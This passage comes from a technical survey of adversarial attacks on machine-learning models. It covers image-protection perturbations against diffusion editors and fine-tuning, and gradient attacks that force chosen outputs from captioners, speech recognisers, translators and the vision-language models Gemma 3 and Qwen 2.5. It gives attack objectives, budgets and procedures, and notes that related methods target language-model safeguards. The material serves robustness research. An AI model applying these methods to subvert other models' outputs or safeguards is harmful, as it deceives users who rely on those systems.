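However, the scores do not rise or fall steadily with w. Liang and Wu suggest that the two objectives may interfere with each other. The variation could also be due to chance, because they generated only 50 images per setting, too few for a stable FID.

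The choice of target mattered at least as much as the choice of objective. When Liang and Wu used only the encoder objective against DreamBooth, FID was 326 with a black target and 498 with a photo of a building. They had reported that PhotoGuard fails against textual inversion, but the same kind of attack reached an FID of 419 against textual inversion when it used their own target, a dense pattern of the word "MIST". The result of comparing two objectives can therefore depend on the target image.

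### Anti-DreamBooth: perturbing while the model trains

DreamBooth creates a further difficulty for the owner. The model that generates the unwanted pictures has trained on the perturbed photos, so its weights depend on δ. Le, Phung and colleagues (2023), in *Anti-DreamBooth*, write the problem as one optimisation inside another:

maximise over δ: L(θ*, x), where θ* minimises Σ L_DB(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ)

L is the denoising loss for a given prompt. L_DB is DreamBooth's training loss, which adds a term to preserve what the model has already learned about people in general. The owner wants a model trained on the perturbed photos to predict noise badly on clean ones.

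An exact solution would need a complete fine-tuning run for every change to δ. Le and colleagues alternate between the two tasks instead:

1. Copy the current model and fine-tune the copy on a few clean photos of the person.
2. Perturb the photos meant for publication so that the copy's denoising loss on them rises.
3. Fine-tune the current model on the perturbed photos and return to step 1.

This is only an approximation, since step 2 raises the loss on perturbed photos while the stated goal concerns clean ones.

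The experiments covered 50 people from each of two sets of face photos, with four protected photos per person. On VGGFace2, protection raised the share of generated pictures without a detectable face from 7% to 63%. When a face was detected, its similarity to the real person fell from 0.63 to 0.33. In a study with 40 participants, people judged an average of 4.72 out of 6 pictures to be good quality without protection, and 0.42 with it.

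The evidence that alternating helps is weaker than the evidence that the protection works. A simpler version, which fine-tunes the model once on clean photos and then attacks it, reached 56% on VGGFace2 with the same similarity as the alternating version, 0.33. On CelebA-HQ it did slightly better than the alternating version, at 34% against 31%.

Le and colleagues also tried to steer the model's predictions towards one target picture, so that the perturbations on different photos would not cancel each other out. On VGGFace2 this left the share of pictures without a face at 7%, the same as with no protection. The protection depends on covering nearly all of a person's photos. The share fell from 63% to 29% when two of the four photos used for fine-tuning were clean, and to 8% when three were.

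### The score-distillation shortcut

To attack the denoising loss, a program has to send the gradient back through the denoiser, the largest network in the model. For one random draw, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

2√ᾱₜ · Mᵀ · Jᵀ · (n̂ − n)

where M is the encoder's Jacobian and J the denoiser's. Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Effective Protection Against Diffusion Based Mimicry Through Score Distillation*, replace J with the identity matrix. Apart from a weight that depends on t, this leaves

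√ᾱₜ · Mᵀ · (n̂ − n)

The idea comes from score distillation sampling, a technique for generating 3D objects from text. The program still runs the denoiser forwards to obtain n̂, but no longer stores its intermediate values or runs it backwards. A 100-step attack took about 30 seconds instead of 65, and used 8 gigabytes of memory instead of 16.

Suppose the latent code is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and ᾱₜ = 0.5. The best possible denoiser then predicts 0.71zₜ, so its derivative J is 0.71. Dropping J, as the shortcut does, changes the gradient's size but not its sign, so an attack that uses only the sign takes the same step. In a real denoiser, J is a large matrix that can also change the gradient's direction, so the shortcut needs testing.

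Xue and colleagues tested the shortened version of AdvDM with SDEdit, which edits a picture by adding noise and then denoising it with a prompt. At the weakest of three editing strengths, edits of unprotected pictures had an FID of 62. AdvDM raised the FID to 252 and the shortened version raised it to 243, so shortening the attack made it only slightly less effective.

### Lowering the loss also spoils edits

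In the one-number example, the average denoising loss for a code z is 0.25 + 0.25z². A code at 1 has a loss of 0.5. Moving it to 2 raises the loss to 1.25, and moving it to 0 lowers the loss to 0.25. Both changes move the code the same distance, so a decoder could turn either result into a different picture.

Xue and colleagues found a similar effect in a real model when they reversed the sign of AdvDM's steps. The new perturbation lowers the denoising loss, so it should help the model predict the noise, but it still protected the pictures because the edits came out blurred. The table compares the two directions at a budget of 16/255. The last column shows how 53 people ranked the protections by strength, with higher scores for stronger ones.

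| Protection | FID of edits | LPIPS | People's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0.09 | 1.16 |
| Raise the loss (AdvDM) | 252 | 0.51 | 2.03 |
| Raise the loss, with the shortcut | 243 | 0.51 | – |
| Lower the loss | 199 | 0.60 | – |
| Lower the loss, with the shortcut | 206 | 0.54 | 4.34 |
| PhotoGuard's encoder attack, Mist target | 342 | 0.54 | 3.23 |
| Mist | 347 | 0.54 | 3.19 |

People ranked the loss-lowering attack as the strongest protection, but it ranked last by FID. AdvDM may score better on FID because the colourful patterns it puts into an edit are further from normal pictures than a blur is. People also found the loss-lowering attack's perturbation, which follows edges already in the picture, more natural, rating it 4.55 against 2.94 for AdvDM.

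Their explanation is based on the shortcut's gradient, which is also the gradient of a weighted KL divergence between the noisy versions of one picture and the model's overall distribution of noisy pictures. Lowering this divergence pulls the picture towards what is typical. In a simplified case, that is the average of the training data, which is blurry because it combines many pictures. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* found high likelihoods for blurry images, which fits this explanation. Xue and colleagues offer the explanation as a possible reason, but a perturbation of 16/255 is too small to bring a picture close to the average of a whole dataset.

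Lowering the training loss also spoils edits, so a higher loss cannot be the general cause of the harm. Displacement of the latent code is a better candidate, because raising and lowering the loss both produce it, and Xue and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the encoder. The direction still determines the kind of damage, and which direction works better can depend on the task. Against textual inversion, Xue and colleagues rated raising the loss as clearly more effective than lowering it. This is plausible because the imitator learns the new word by lowering the loss, and pictures that already have a low loss do little to hinder this.

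### Attacking the path that an editor follows

AdvDM disturbs single noise predictions at random times, but many editors add no random noise. They use DDIM inversion, which runs a deterministic version of the denoising process backwards from a photo to the noise that would regenerate it. The editor then generates a new picture from that noise with a changed prompt. Hong, Son and colleagues (2025), in *DIA*, attack this path as a whole, with two alternative objectives:

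DIA-PT: maximise ‖inv(enc(x + δ)) − enc(x + δ)‖²

DIA-R: maximise ‖R(x + δ) − (x + δ)‖²

Here inv inverts a code to noise, and R inverts the photo and regenerates it without editing it. DIA-R has the form of an autoencoder's training loss, so, as in the two-pixel example, a high value does not by itself show that edits will fail. For DIA-PT, Hong and colleagues hold enc(x + δ) constant while computing each gradient, so the gradient accounts only for changes in the inverted noise.

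Storing every intermediate value along the path would need too much memory, so the program keeps only the latent code at each step, then recomputes one step at a time and passes the gradient back through it. This needs 6 to 7 gigabytes. With 20 attack steps and a path of 10 denoising steps, DIA-PT takes about 40 seconds per picture and DIA-R about 110.

The test used a budget of 0.05 and PIE-Bench, a set of 700 pictures with editing instructions. The scores below come from CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a text. A lower score means the edit matches its prompt less well. All four editors start from DDIM inversion.

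| Editor | No protection | PhotoGuard | AdvDM | DIA-PT | DIA-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DDIM | 25.7 | 24.6 | 24.5 | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| MasaCtrl | 25.0 | 22.9 | 22.3 | 18.3 | 19.3 |
| PnP | 26.1 | 24.7 | 23.3 | 20.8 | 18.4 |
| Prompt-to-Prompt | 25.9 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 26.0 | 26.0 |

Following the editor's path helped considerably with MasaCtrl and PnP. On plain DDIM, an encoder attack called PID scored 21.2, better than either version of DIA. No method stopped Prompt-to-Prompt from matching the prompt. Hong and colleagues explain that this combination edits so aggressively that it does not preserve the original content even without protection.

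The advantage also shrinks when the editor takes more, smaller steps. On 140 pictures with plain DDIM, DIA-PT scored 20.3 and PhotoGuard 22.2 with 20 steps. With 1,000 steps, they scored 24.2 and 24.4, against 25.8 for unprotected pictures. An editor can therefore undo much of the gain by using more steps, though the edit takes longer.

### Objectives for newer editors

Later work has moved further from the training loss. *Dual Attention Guided Defense Against Malicious Edits* (2025) tries to disrupt both where an editor changes an image and how it makes the change. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* (2026) computes one perturbation for all images, so owners do not have to run an attack on each one.

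Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SPIN*, aim at the finished edit, as PhotoGuard's costlier attack does, but predict it from an early denoising state. They cover two kinds of editor. InstructPix2Pix is a diffusion model that predicts noise, so the estimate of the finished code is

ẑ₀ = (zₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · n̂) / √ᾱₜ

Stable Diffusion 3 uses flow matching. It mixes code and noise as zₜ = (1 − t)z₀ + tn and predicts the velocity v = n − z₀, which gives

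ẑ₀ = zₜ − t · v̂

For example, if z₀ = 2, n = −1 and t = 0.9, then zₜ is −0.7, the velocity is −3, and the formula recovers z₀ in a single step. A real network's estimate is closer to an average of all the edits that are still possible.

The attack runs the editor to an early state, adds K different draws of noise to get K slightly different continuations, and estimates the finished code for each. Its objective is

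maximise the average over k of 1 − cos(ẑ₀⁽ᵏ⁾, z_ref) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where z_ref is the final code from a complete edit of the unprotected picture. Using several continuations should keep the perturbation from depending on one path. This matters because the owner does not know which instruction a stranger will type.

Gu and colleagues perturbed 500 pictures, using 20 steps of 1/255 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested each picture with the instruction used to build the perturbation and with five others. On the two editors, the protection succeeded 90% and 94% of the time with the known instruction, and 85% and 91% with the others. It beat every earlier method they tested, including AdvDM, Mist and both PhotoGuard attacks. They used the stricter kind of success rate proposed in *Semantic Mismatch and Perceptual Degradation*, with two vision-language models as judges, so the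 figures depend on how well those models recognise a failed edit.

A perturbation that works on the model it was built for may fail on another. *Towards Transferable Defense Against Malicious Image Edits* (2025) describes this as a persistent problem, especially between different architectures, and *MIRAGE* (2026) reports that existing protections fail against commercial editors. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) points out that perturbations can also be easy to remove, sometimes just by JPEG compression. Some protection does carry over between versions of Stable Diffusion. When Hong and colleagues built perturbations on version 1.4 and edited the pictures with version 2.0, DIA-R lowered the CLIP score from 25.8 to 24.2, while DIA-PT lowered it only to 25.2.

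## Experiments that isolate the weak component of a diffusion model

When a perturbation spoils an edit in a latent diffusion model, the failure could lie in the encoder, the denoiser or the decoder, and the output image does not show which. AdvDM, for example, perturbs an image to raise the denoiser's training loss. That loss could rise because the denoiser is easy to mislead, or because the encoder gives a sound denoiser a badly distorted code. Researchers can separate the two explanations by skipping or replacing one component and checking whether the attack still works.

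### Skipping the denoiser, then the encoder

Xue and colleagues first measured how much existing protections change an image's latent code. They perturbed anime, artworks, landscapes and portraits with AdvDM, PhotoGuard and Mist, and put pixels and latent codes on a common scale. The largest change in the code was up to about ten times the largest change in the pixels.

Compression alone can produce some of this stretching. Stable Diffusion turns the 786,432 values of a 512-by-512 picture into 16,384 latent numbers, one for every 48 pixel values. Suppose a latent number is the sum of 48 independent pixel values divided by √48, which gives it the same spread as a single pixel value. Changing each pixel value by 0.01 typically moves the latent number by 0.01 if the signs are random, but moves it by about 0.07 if all the changes have the same sign. The tenfold ratio shows that an attacker can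 use the encoder to combine many small changes into a large one but, as Xue and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the denoiser is robust.

Next they encoded and decoded each protected picture without running the denoiser, and compared the result with a full edit by SDEdit. The same flaws appeared in both: garish colours for AdvDM, traces of the target image for PhotoGuard and Mist, and blur for the attack that lowers the denoising loss. Damage to the latent code is therefore enough to explain the flaws in the edits. However, the comparison was by eye, so it would not show whether the denoiser added more damage of the same kind.

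In the last test, Xue and colleagues bypassed the encoder by running projected gradient descent on the latent codes to raise the denoising loss. They used an L∞ budget of 0.5, nearly ten times the pixel budget on the common scale, and the denoiser's noise predictions still looked reasonable. This is the most direct evidence that the denoiser is robust, but it consists mainly of example pictures and covers only one attack objective.

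### The same tests on fine-tuned models

In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) repeated the last test for an imitator who fine-tunes the model. They adapted Anti-DreamBooth's alternating method to perturb latent codes instead of pixels, then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on those codes. The perturbed codes decoded to pictures with an unexpected change of style, and the fine-tuned model generated pictures much like them. The model could therefore still learn from the perturbed codes, although the perturbation changed what it learned. The experiment was small, and the evidence is again a set of pictures.

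In *Bypassing Copyright Protection in Diffusion-based Customization via Two-Stage Latent Feature Optimization*, Xu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured the damage to the encoder and the denoiser separately. They tested four protections, including AdvDM and Anti-DreamBooth, on faces, cats and sheep with a perturbation budget of 16/255. For the encoder, they measured the LPIPS distance between a picture and its reconstruction after encoding and decoding. On faces, this distance was 0.032 without protection and 0.119 with AdvDM. For the denoiser, they recorded the training loss during DreamBooth fine-tuning. Anti-DreamBooth raised this loss on faces by about 25%, from 1.72 to 2.15.

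For the second measurement, Xu and colleagues computed the loss on codes that the encoder had already distorted, so the result does not isolate the denoiser. They interpret the rise in loss as encoder damage passed on to training. Comparing these codes with ones moved equally far in random directions would show whether the denoiser is also sensitive to the attack's direction.

### Diffusion models without an encoder

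Pixel-space diffusion models add and remove noise directly on the image, so they have no encoder to attack. Xue and Chen (2024, *Pixel is a Barrier*) perturbed images to raise the denoising loss of three latent and three pixel-space models, then edited the perturbed images with SDEdit. The table gives the FID of the edits.

| Model | Works on | No attack | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
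| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Latent codes | 44 | 114 | 178 | 225 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Latent codes | 45 | 113 | 179 | 226 |
| DiT-XL | Latent codes | 131 | 167 | 186 | 220 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 109 | 110 | 110 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 187 | 188 | 188 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 87 | 82 | 86 |

The attack hardly changed the FID of any pixel-space model. Other scores changed a little at the largest budget. For Guided Diffusion, the structural similarity between the edit and the original picture fell from 0.66 to 0.57, compared with a drop from 0.68 to 0.34 for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

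The comparison between DiT-XL and Guided Diffusion is the fairest, since both models were trained on ImageNet and work at 256 by 256 pixels. The DeepFloyd results are harder to interpret because Stage I works on images of only 64 by 64 pixels, and Stage II receives a 64-by-64 copy of the image as a guide. The attack left that copy unchanged, so Stage II may have had clean information about the image.

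Xue and Chen also tried a targeted version of the denoising-loss attack and PhotoGuard's attack on the whole editing process, but neither worked on pixel-space models. A later version of the study, *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks as Protection Against Diffusion-based Mimicry*, adds that attacks designed for these models failed too.

Yang and colleagues suggest two further reasons why a pixel-space model that removes perturbations is hard to attack. The model is not retrained on the perturbed pictures, so the perturbations cannot corrupt its weights. It also starts from a moderate noise level, where the picture's broad structure is already fixed. Neither reason explains the gap in the table, because Xue and Chen used SDEdit on both kinds of model without retraining either.

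### Robust denoiser or badly aimed attack

Xue and Chen argue that a denoiser trained on many levels of Gaussian noise is not easily misled by a small perturbation mixed with more noise. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, so that a budget of 16/255 allows a change of 0.125. At a timestep where ᾱₜ = 0.5, the change shrinks to 0.09, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.71. If an encoder first amplified the change tenfold, it would be 0.89 at that timestep, larger than the noise's standard deviation.

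This comparison considers one value at a time, but a 256-by-256 picture has 196,608 values. Across all of them, the shrunken perturbation has an L2 norm of about 39, while the noise along any one direction still has a standard deviation of 0.71. The noise therefore does not hide the perturbation, and a network could respond strongly to it. If the denoiser does not, either it has learned to ignore such patterns or the attack has not found one that affects it.

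Xue and colleagues found that the gradient through the denoiser is weak and unstable compared with the gradient through the encoder. A weak gradient can cause an attack to miss a vulnerability, as with ill-conditioned autoencoders, so a failed attack on the denoising loss is only moderate evidence that the denoiser is robust.

Shih, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, changed the objective. Their attack, AtkPDM, targets the inside of the denoiser. The denoisers they attacked are U-Nets, networks that shrink a picture through a series of layers and then enlarge it again, with shortcuts between layers of equal size. AtkPDM works as follows:

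1. Add noise to the original and the perturbed picture at the same random time t.
2. Run both through the U-Net as far as its middle block, where the picture is smallest.
3. Move the perturbed picture so that the 2-Wasserstein distance between the two sets of features grows.
4. If the perturbed picture now differs too much from the original, move it back until it is within the limit.

The limit in step 4 is a distance between features of an image classifier, so it cannot be converted into an L∞ budget. A second version, AtkPDM+, makes the changes in the latent space of Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and decodes them into pixels, which gives more natural-looking perturbations. The attacked model does not use this autoencoder.

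Shih and colleagues tested models trained on churches, cats and faces, using 30 pictures for each. They edited each original picture and its perturbed version with the same random seed. The table gives LPIPS distances between the two pictures and then between their edits.

| Attack | Churches: picture | Churches: edit | Cats: picture | Cats: edit | Faces: picture | Faces: edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
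| Raise the denoising loss | 0.73 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Lower the denoising loss | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| AtkPDM | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| AtkPDM+ | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.24 |

With the older objectives, the denoiser removed most of a very visible perturbation. On faces, an attack that raised the loss changed the pictures by 0.64 but their edits by only 0.02. With AtkPDM, a smaller perturbation damaged the edits more.

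In a further test on pictures of churches, Shih and colleagues isolated the effect of the objective by giving the denoising-loss attack the same limit on visible change and the same latent-space search as AtkPDM+. Both attacks then changed the pictures by 0.13, but the denoising-loss attack changed the edits by 0.08, while AtkPDM+ changed them by 0.33. Much of the earlier failure on pixel-space models therefore came from the choice of objective.

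Yang and colleagues attacked a pixel-space U-Net through its denoising loss and compared its activations for clean and perturbed images. The activations hardly differed in the downsampling half or the middle block. They diverged in the upsampling half but had nearly converged again by the output. Yang and colleagues think the skip connections from early layers, which the perturbation barely affects, bring the output back to normal. AtkPDM forces a difference in the middle block, where the denoising-loss attack produces almost none.

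Pixel-space models still look harder to attack than latent ones. When Shih and colleagues used AtkPDM on latent models, it changed the pictures by 0.24 to 0.31 and their edits by 0.72 to 0.78. The edits changed nearly twice as much as they did with pixel-space models, for about the same visible change to the pictures. This ratio is rough because the latent models were tested with a different procedure. On DeepFloyd IF, the only text-guided pixel-space model in the study, AtkPDM+ changed the edits by only 0.10. The perturbation was also smaller than in the other tests, at 0.06, so this result does not show how much a larger one could change the edits.

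*On the Robustness of Latent Diffusion Models* (2023) seems to contradict the claim that the encoder is the weak point. It attacked one part of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a time by maximising the L2 distance between that part's outputs for the original and perturbed images, with a budget of 0.1 and 15 steps. The structural similarity between edits of the two images fell to 0.08 when the attack targeted a group of layers inside the denoiser, but only to 0.23 when it targeted the encoder, a smaller drop than plain Gaussian noise caused (0.20).

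The attack on the denoiser's layers also passed its perturbation through the encoder, so it could exploit the encoder's stretching to disturb the denoiser. The result therefore shows which objective works better, but not which component is weaker. An encoder attack that does no better than noise also suggests a poor search for the perturbation, since PhotoGuard's encoder attack clearly beat random noise. On InstructPix2Pix the order reversed, with a similarity of 0.13 for the encoder attack and 0.15 for the denoiser attack.

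Later attacks on latent models also use objectives beyond the denoising loss. *Anti-Inpainting* (2025) targets features throughout the U-Net because the network's final noise prediction poorly reflects its internal computation. Gu and colleagues warn that later denoising steps may weaken the effect of an objective measured partway through an edit, a risk that applies to AtkPDM.

Yang and colleagues then designed AntiPure, a perturbation meant to survive a pixel-space model that cleans pictures before an imitator uses them. One term of its objective alters fine detail in small patches of the predicted clean picture, where the denoiser has the least control. Another makes the denoiser's outputs at different timesteps more alike, so that it adapts less well to the current noise level. Yang and colleagues considered it unfeasible to change the picture's structure this way and aimed only for visible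 flaws. They report more distortion than earlier protections achieved, but they measured it after the imitator had fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the cleaned pictures. The perturbation had therefore also passed through a vulnerable encoder, so the result is only weak evidence about the pixel-space denoiser alone.

### Hardening the encoder

If the encoder carries most of the damage, replacing it with a more stable one should disarm the perturbations even though the denoiser stays the same. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* provides such a test. Its method, SRL-VAE, applies adversarial training to Stable Diffusion's encoder and leaves the decoder and denoiser unchanged:

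1. For each training picture x, run a 10-step output attack with a budget of 8/255. The attack maximises the squared error between x and the reconstruction of the perturbed picture, plus a multiple of their LPIPS distance.
2. Adjust the encoder to lower the same quantity on the perturbed picture.
3. At the same time, penalise any difference between the new and the original encoder's output for the clean picture, so that the existing denoiser can still use the codes.

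Training took 5,000 steps with 20 pictures each, about one pass through 100,000 pictures. The researchers then took 100 ImageNet pictures, protected them with PhotoGuard, Mist and Glaze (a tool for artists that also attacks the encoder), and edited both the protected pictures and the originals. The table compares the two sets of edits. A lower FID and a higher CLIP similarity mean the protection had less effect.

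| Protection | FID, original encoder | FID, SRL-VAE | CLIP, original encoder | CLIP, SRL-VAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 221 | 68 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| Mist | 146 | 61 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Glaze | 86 | 57 | 0.84 | 0.91 |

Changing only the encoder removed much of the effect of all three protections. This is stronger evidence that the damage travels through the encoder than a resemblance between images would be. However, it does not show how robust the new encoder is, because the perturbations apparently targeted the original one. An adaptive attack computed against SRL-VAE could do more damage.

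Adversarial training often makes a model worse on clean inputs, but here it did little harm. On 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, the FID of reconstructions improved from 8.8 to 7.9 and structural similarity rose from 0.74 to 0.76, while LPIPS worsened slightly, from 0.14 to 0.15. Without the penalty in step 3, pixel accuracy improved further, but FID and LPIPS became much worse, rising to 15.5 and 0.23. A weaker penalty made the encoder more robust. On pictures protected by PhotoGuard, the LPIPS error was 0.67 with the original encoder, 0.55 with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 0.32 with the chosen weight of 0.01.

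The researchers also trained a new diffusion model on each encoder's codes. The FID was 91.5 with the original encoder and 91.3 with SRL-VAE. Both models had trained for only 10 passes through ImageNet and generated poor pictures, so the similar scores rule out a large loss of quality from SRL-VAE but not a small one.

A hardened encoder defeats the perturbations people use to protect their pictures, but it also defends model developers against Nightshade, which perturbs training pictures so that a model learns to draw, for example, a car when asked for a cake. With SRL-VAE, attack success stayed low at every share of poisoned pictures tested, and also at a perturbation budget of 15/255, nearly twice the budget used in training.

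### Newer architectures

Many newer image models replace the U-Net with a transformer but still work on latent codes. The attack on DiT-XL, one such model, shows that the vulnerability does not depend on the U-Net. *Universal Image Immunization against Diffusion-based Image Editing via Semantic Injection* tested perturbations generated with Stable Diffusion 1.5 on two newer latent transformers, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Both differ from version 1.5 in encoder and denoiser, so the test does not separate the effects of the two components.

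The evidence that pixel-space models resist attack comes from U-Nets, an older design. Neither Xue and Chen nor Shih and colleagues attacked any other kind of pixel-space model. A pixel-space transformer, which lacks the skip connections between the downsampling and upsampling halves of a U-Net, might respond differently.

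## Experiments on text, speech, medical scans and radio links

Gradient attacks also work on models that describe pictures, transcribe speech, translate sentences, reconstruct medical scans or decode radio signals. The attacker chooses an objective that suits the model's output and a measure of perturbation size that suits its input.

### The loss of a sentence

The training loss of a text model depends on the probability of each word given the input x and the words before it. For a whole sentence w₁, …, w_N these probabilities multiply, so the loss is a sum with one term per word:

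−log P(w | x) = −Σ log P(wₜ | x, w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

For example, three words with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 make a sentence with a probability of 0.01 and a loss of about 4.6. In a targeted attack, the attacker sets w to the sentence they want and changes x to lower the loss.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, used this loss against Show-and-Tell, which encodes a photo with an image-recognition network and then writes a caption word by word. Their attack, Show-and-Fool, minimises c times the loss plus the squared L2 norm of the perturbation, and searches for a suitable c for each photo. They also tried a loss based on zₜ(k), the raw score of word k at position t:

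Σ max(−ε, max over k ≠ wₜ of zₜ(k) − zₜ(wₜ))

Here ε is a margin, not the perturbation budget. A target word only has to score higher than the alternatives, so its loss term stops decreasing once it leads by ε. The attack can then focus on the words that are not yet in the lead. The two losses gave similar results.

The test used 1,000 photos. The target for each was a caption the model had written for another photo, so the model was able to produce it. The attack produced the exact target caption for 95.8% of the photos. The successful perturbations had a mean L2 norm of 2.21, with pixel values from −1 to 1. At the recognition network's usual input size of 299 by 299 pixels, this typically changes each pixel value by about half a brightness step on a 0–255 scale.

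Chen and colleagues also attacked the image-recognition network alone, aiming for a wrong label. Both attacks they tried always fooled it, but the target label or a broader term for it appeared in only 22.4% and 34.5% of the captions, even though the perturbations were larger. The gap is only approximate because the comparison used different photos and targets, but it suggests that an attacker who wants to control a caption needs gradients through the whole model. *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning* (2019) later extended the method to captions in which the attacker fixes only some words and their positions.

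### Speech and the problem of timing

A speech recogniser also has to align a recording with the letters in its transcript. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, which divides a recording into 50 frames per second and outputs probabilities for the letters, the space and a blank symbol in each frame. A decoding program then merges repeated symbols and removes the blanks.

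Several sequences can therefore give the same text, and the connectionist temporal classification (CTC) loss used in training is the negative logarithm of their total probability. Suppose there are two frames, the letter "a" has a probability of 0.6 in the first and 0.5 in the second, and the blank has the remaining probability in each. The sequences "a, a", "a, blank" and "blank, a" all produce the text "a", so its probability is 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.8 and the loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

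Sound samples are numbers that can change in very small steps, so the attack works much as it does on images. Carlini and Wagner minimised the squared L2 norm of the perturbation plus a constant c times the CTC loss of the chosen phrase, and capped the perturbation's peak loudness. They lowered the cap after each success until the attack failed.

On 100 recordings with 10 target phrases each, the attack always produced the exact phrase. On average, the peak of the perturbation was 31 decibels below the peak of the recording, or about 2.8% of its amplitude. The 95% range was about 0.6% to 18%. Carlini and Wagner compare the average to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking, but they report no listening test.

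Lowering the CTC loss uses some of the perturbation on letters that are already right. If the target is "ABCD" and the model already transcribes "ABCX", lowering the loss also raises the probability of the "A". A second stage, with a margin loss like the one for captions, reduced the perturbation's average peak to about 1.3% of the recording's. However, these perturbations were reliable only with a decoder that picks the most likely symbol in every frame. A decoder that compares several sequences often returned a phrase close to the target but not identical to it.

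A single step of the fast gradient sign method could cause errors but could not produce a chosen phrase. The loss fell quickly at first along the step's direction and then levelled off, so the gradient at the original recording was a poor guide to the distant input that produced the phrase.

The perturbations stopped working when played through a loudspeaker and recorded with a microphone, and faint random noise was enough to remove the chosen phrase. They needed about three times the amplitude to survive such noise and five to six times to survive MP3 compression.

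### Searching over real words

Words, unlike pixels and sound samples, cannot change by tiny amounts. Models represent each word as a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and an attacker can compute a gradient for that vector. But changing the vector usually produces one that doesn't match any word.

Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, first tried letting the vectors move freely and replacing each with the nearest real word at the end. On a summarisation model, this failed to produce the chosen words for all 100 test sentences. Their method instead returns to real words at every step:

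1. Compute the gradient for all the word vectors and take a step.
2. Shrink each word's total change by a fixed length, and undo it completely if it was shorter than that. This leaves most words untouched.
3. Replace each changed vector with that of the nearest word in the vocabulary.

A further penalty keeps the search close to real words, so that the replacement in step 3 does less harm.

Seq2Sick and a version of Show-and-Fool both try to make chosen keywords appear anywhere in the output. They find the position where each keyword is closest to having the top score, and raise its score there. They exclude positions that another keyword has already taken, because otherwise they could try to put both "dog" and "cat" in the same place. The table compares results for photo captions with those for an English-to-German translation model, which was tested on 500 sentences averaging 11.5 words.

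| Keywords | Captions: success | Captions: mean L2 norm | Translation: success | Translation: words changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 97.1% | 1.59 | 100% | 1.8 |
| Two | 97.5% | 2.36 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| Three | 96.0% | 2.63 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

With three keywords, the translation attack had to change almost half of an average sentence and still failed in three out of ten cases. Cheng and colleagues conclude that these models are more robust than image classifiers, because the attacker has to change whole words and the possible outputs are almost unlimited.

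In another test, the attack had to change the word at every position in the translation. It succeeded for 89.4% of the sentences, with 3.5 words changed on average. This criterion is easier to meet than it sounds, because the same word can reappear at a different position. In one success, the translation "Ein Kind im Wasser" (a child in the water) became one beginning "Kinder sind in der Wasser" (children are in the water, with a wrong article), which moved "Wasser" from fourth to fifth position.

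The altered sentences also did not always keep their meaning. The attack changed "swim trunks jump" to "dog Leon comes" to get the German words for "dog" and "sits" into the translation. A correct translation of the new sentence would also mention a dog, so part of this success is not an error by the model. In a summarisation test, an automatic tool found a change of sentiment in only 2.2% of 500 cases. Cheng and colleagues cite this as evidence that the sentences stay similar, but a sentence can change its subject entirely and keep its sentiment.

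These systems used recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. Cheng and colleagues also attacked a transformer, the design behind current language models, and their success rate with one keyword was 17% lower. Researchers have since used related methods against the safeguards of language models.

### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about pictures output text, but their image input can be changed in tiny steps. Krishnamurthy Ramanaik and colleagues tested GRILL, their attack that combines distances at many layers, on Gemma 3 (4.3 billion weights) and Qwen 2.5 (8.3 billion). They treated the models' word scores as the output and the values inside the vision and language layers as latent codes. Both models have many layers with singular values close to zero, the condition under which GRILL had helped most on autoencoders.

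The GRILL paper tests attacks on Gemma 3 using 300 ImageNet pictures, each attacked separately with L∞ budgets between 0.0005 and 0.0009. It compares the model's descriptions before and after each attack with BERTScore, which uses another language model's word vectors to measure how similar two texts are in meaning. GRILL lowered the similarity more than five existing attacks did. In the published examples, the existing attacks changed the descriptions only slightly, while GRILL caused the model to leave out objects or context.

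The evidence for Qwen 2.5 consists only of such examples, because measuring enough pictures would have taken too much computation. The budgets for this model ran from 0.001 to 0.005. (The paper's discussion of the examples appears to swap the two models' budgets. The figures here follow its list of settings.)

GRILL's advantage disappears at larger budgets, as it does on autoencoders. The experiment therefore shows that existing attacks can miss a weakness at very small budgets, but it does not show that GRILL is stronger in general. BERTScore measures only how much a description changed, so a different but accurate description would also lower it.

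The Gemma budgets are so small that saving the image in an ordinary file might erase the perturbation. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the step between the usual 256 brightness levels is about 0.004. A change of 0.0009 is less than a quarter of a step, so saving the image would normally round it away. An attacker would then have to pass unrounded values directly to the model.

### Medical scans from incomplete measurements

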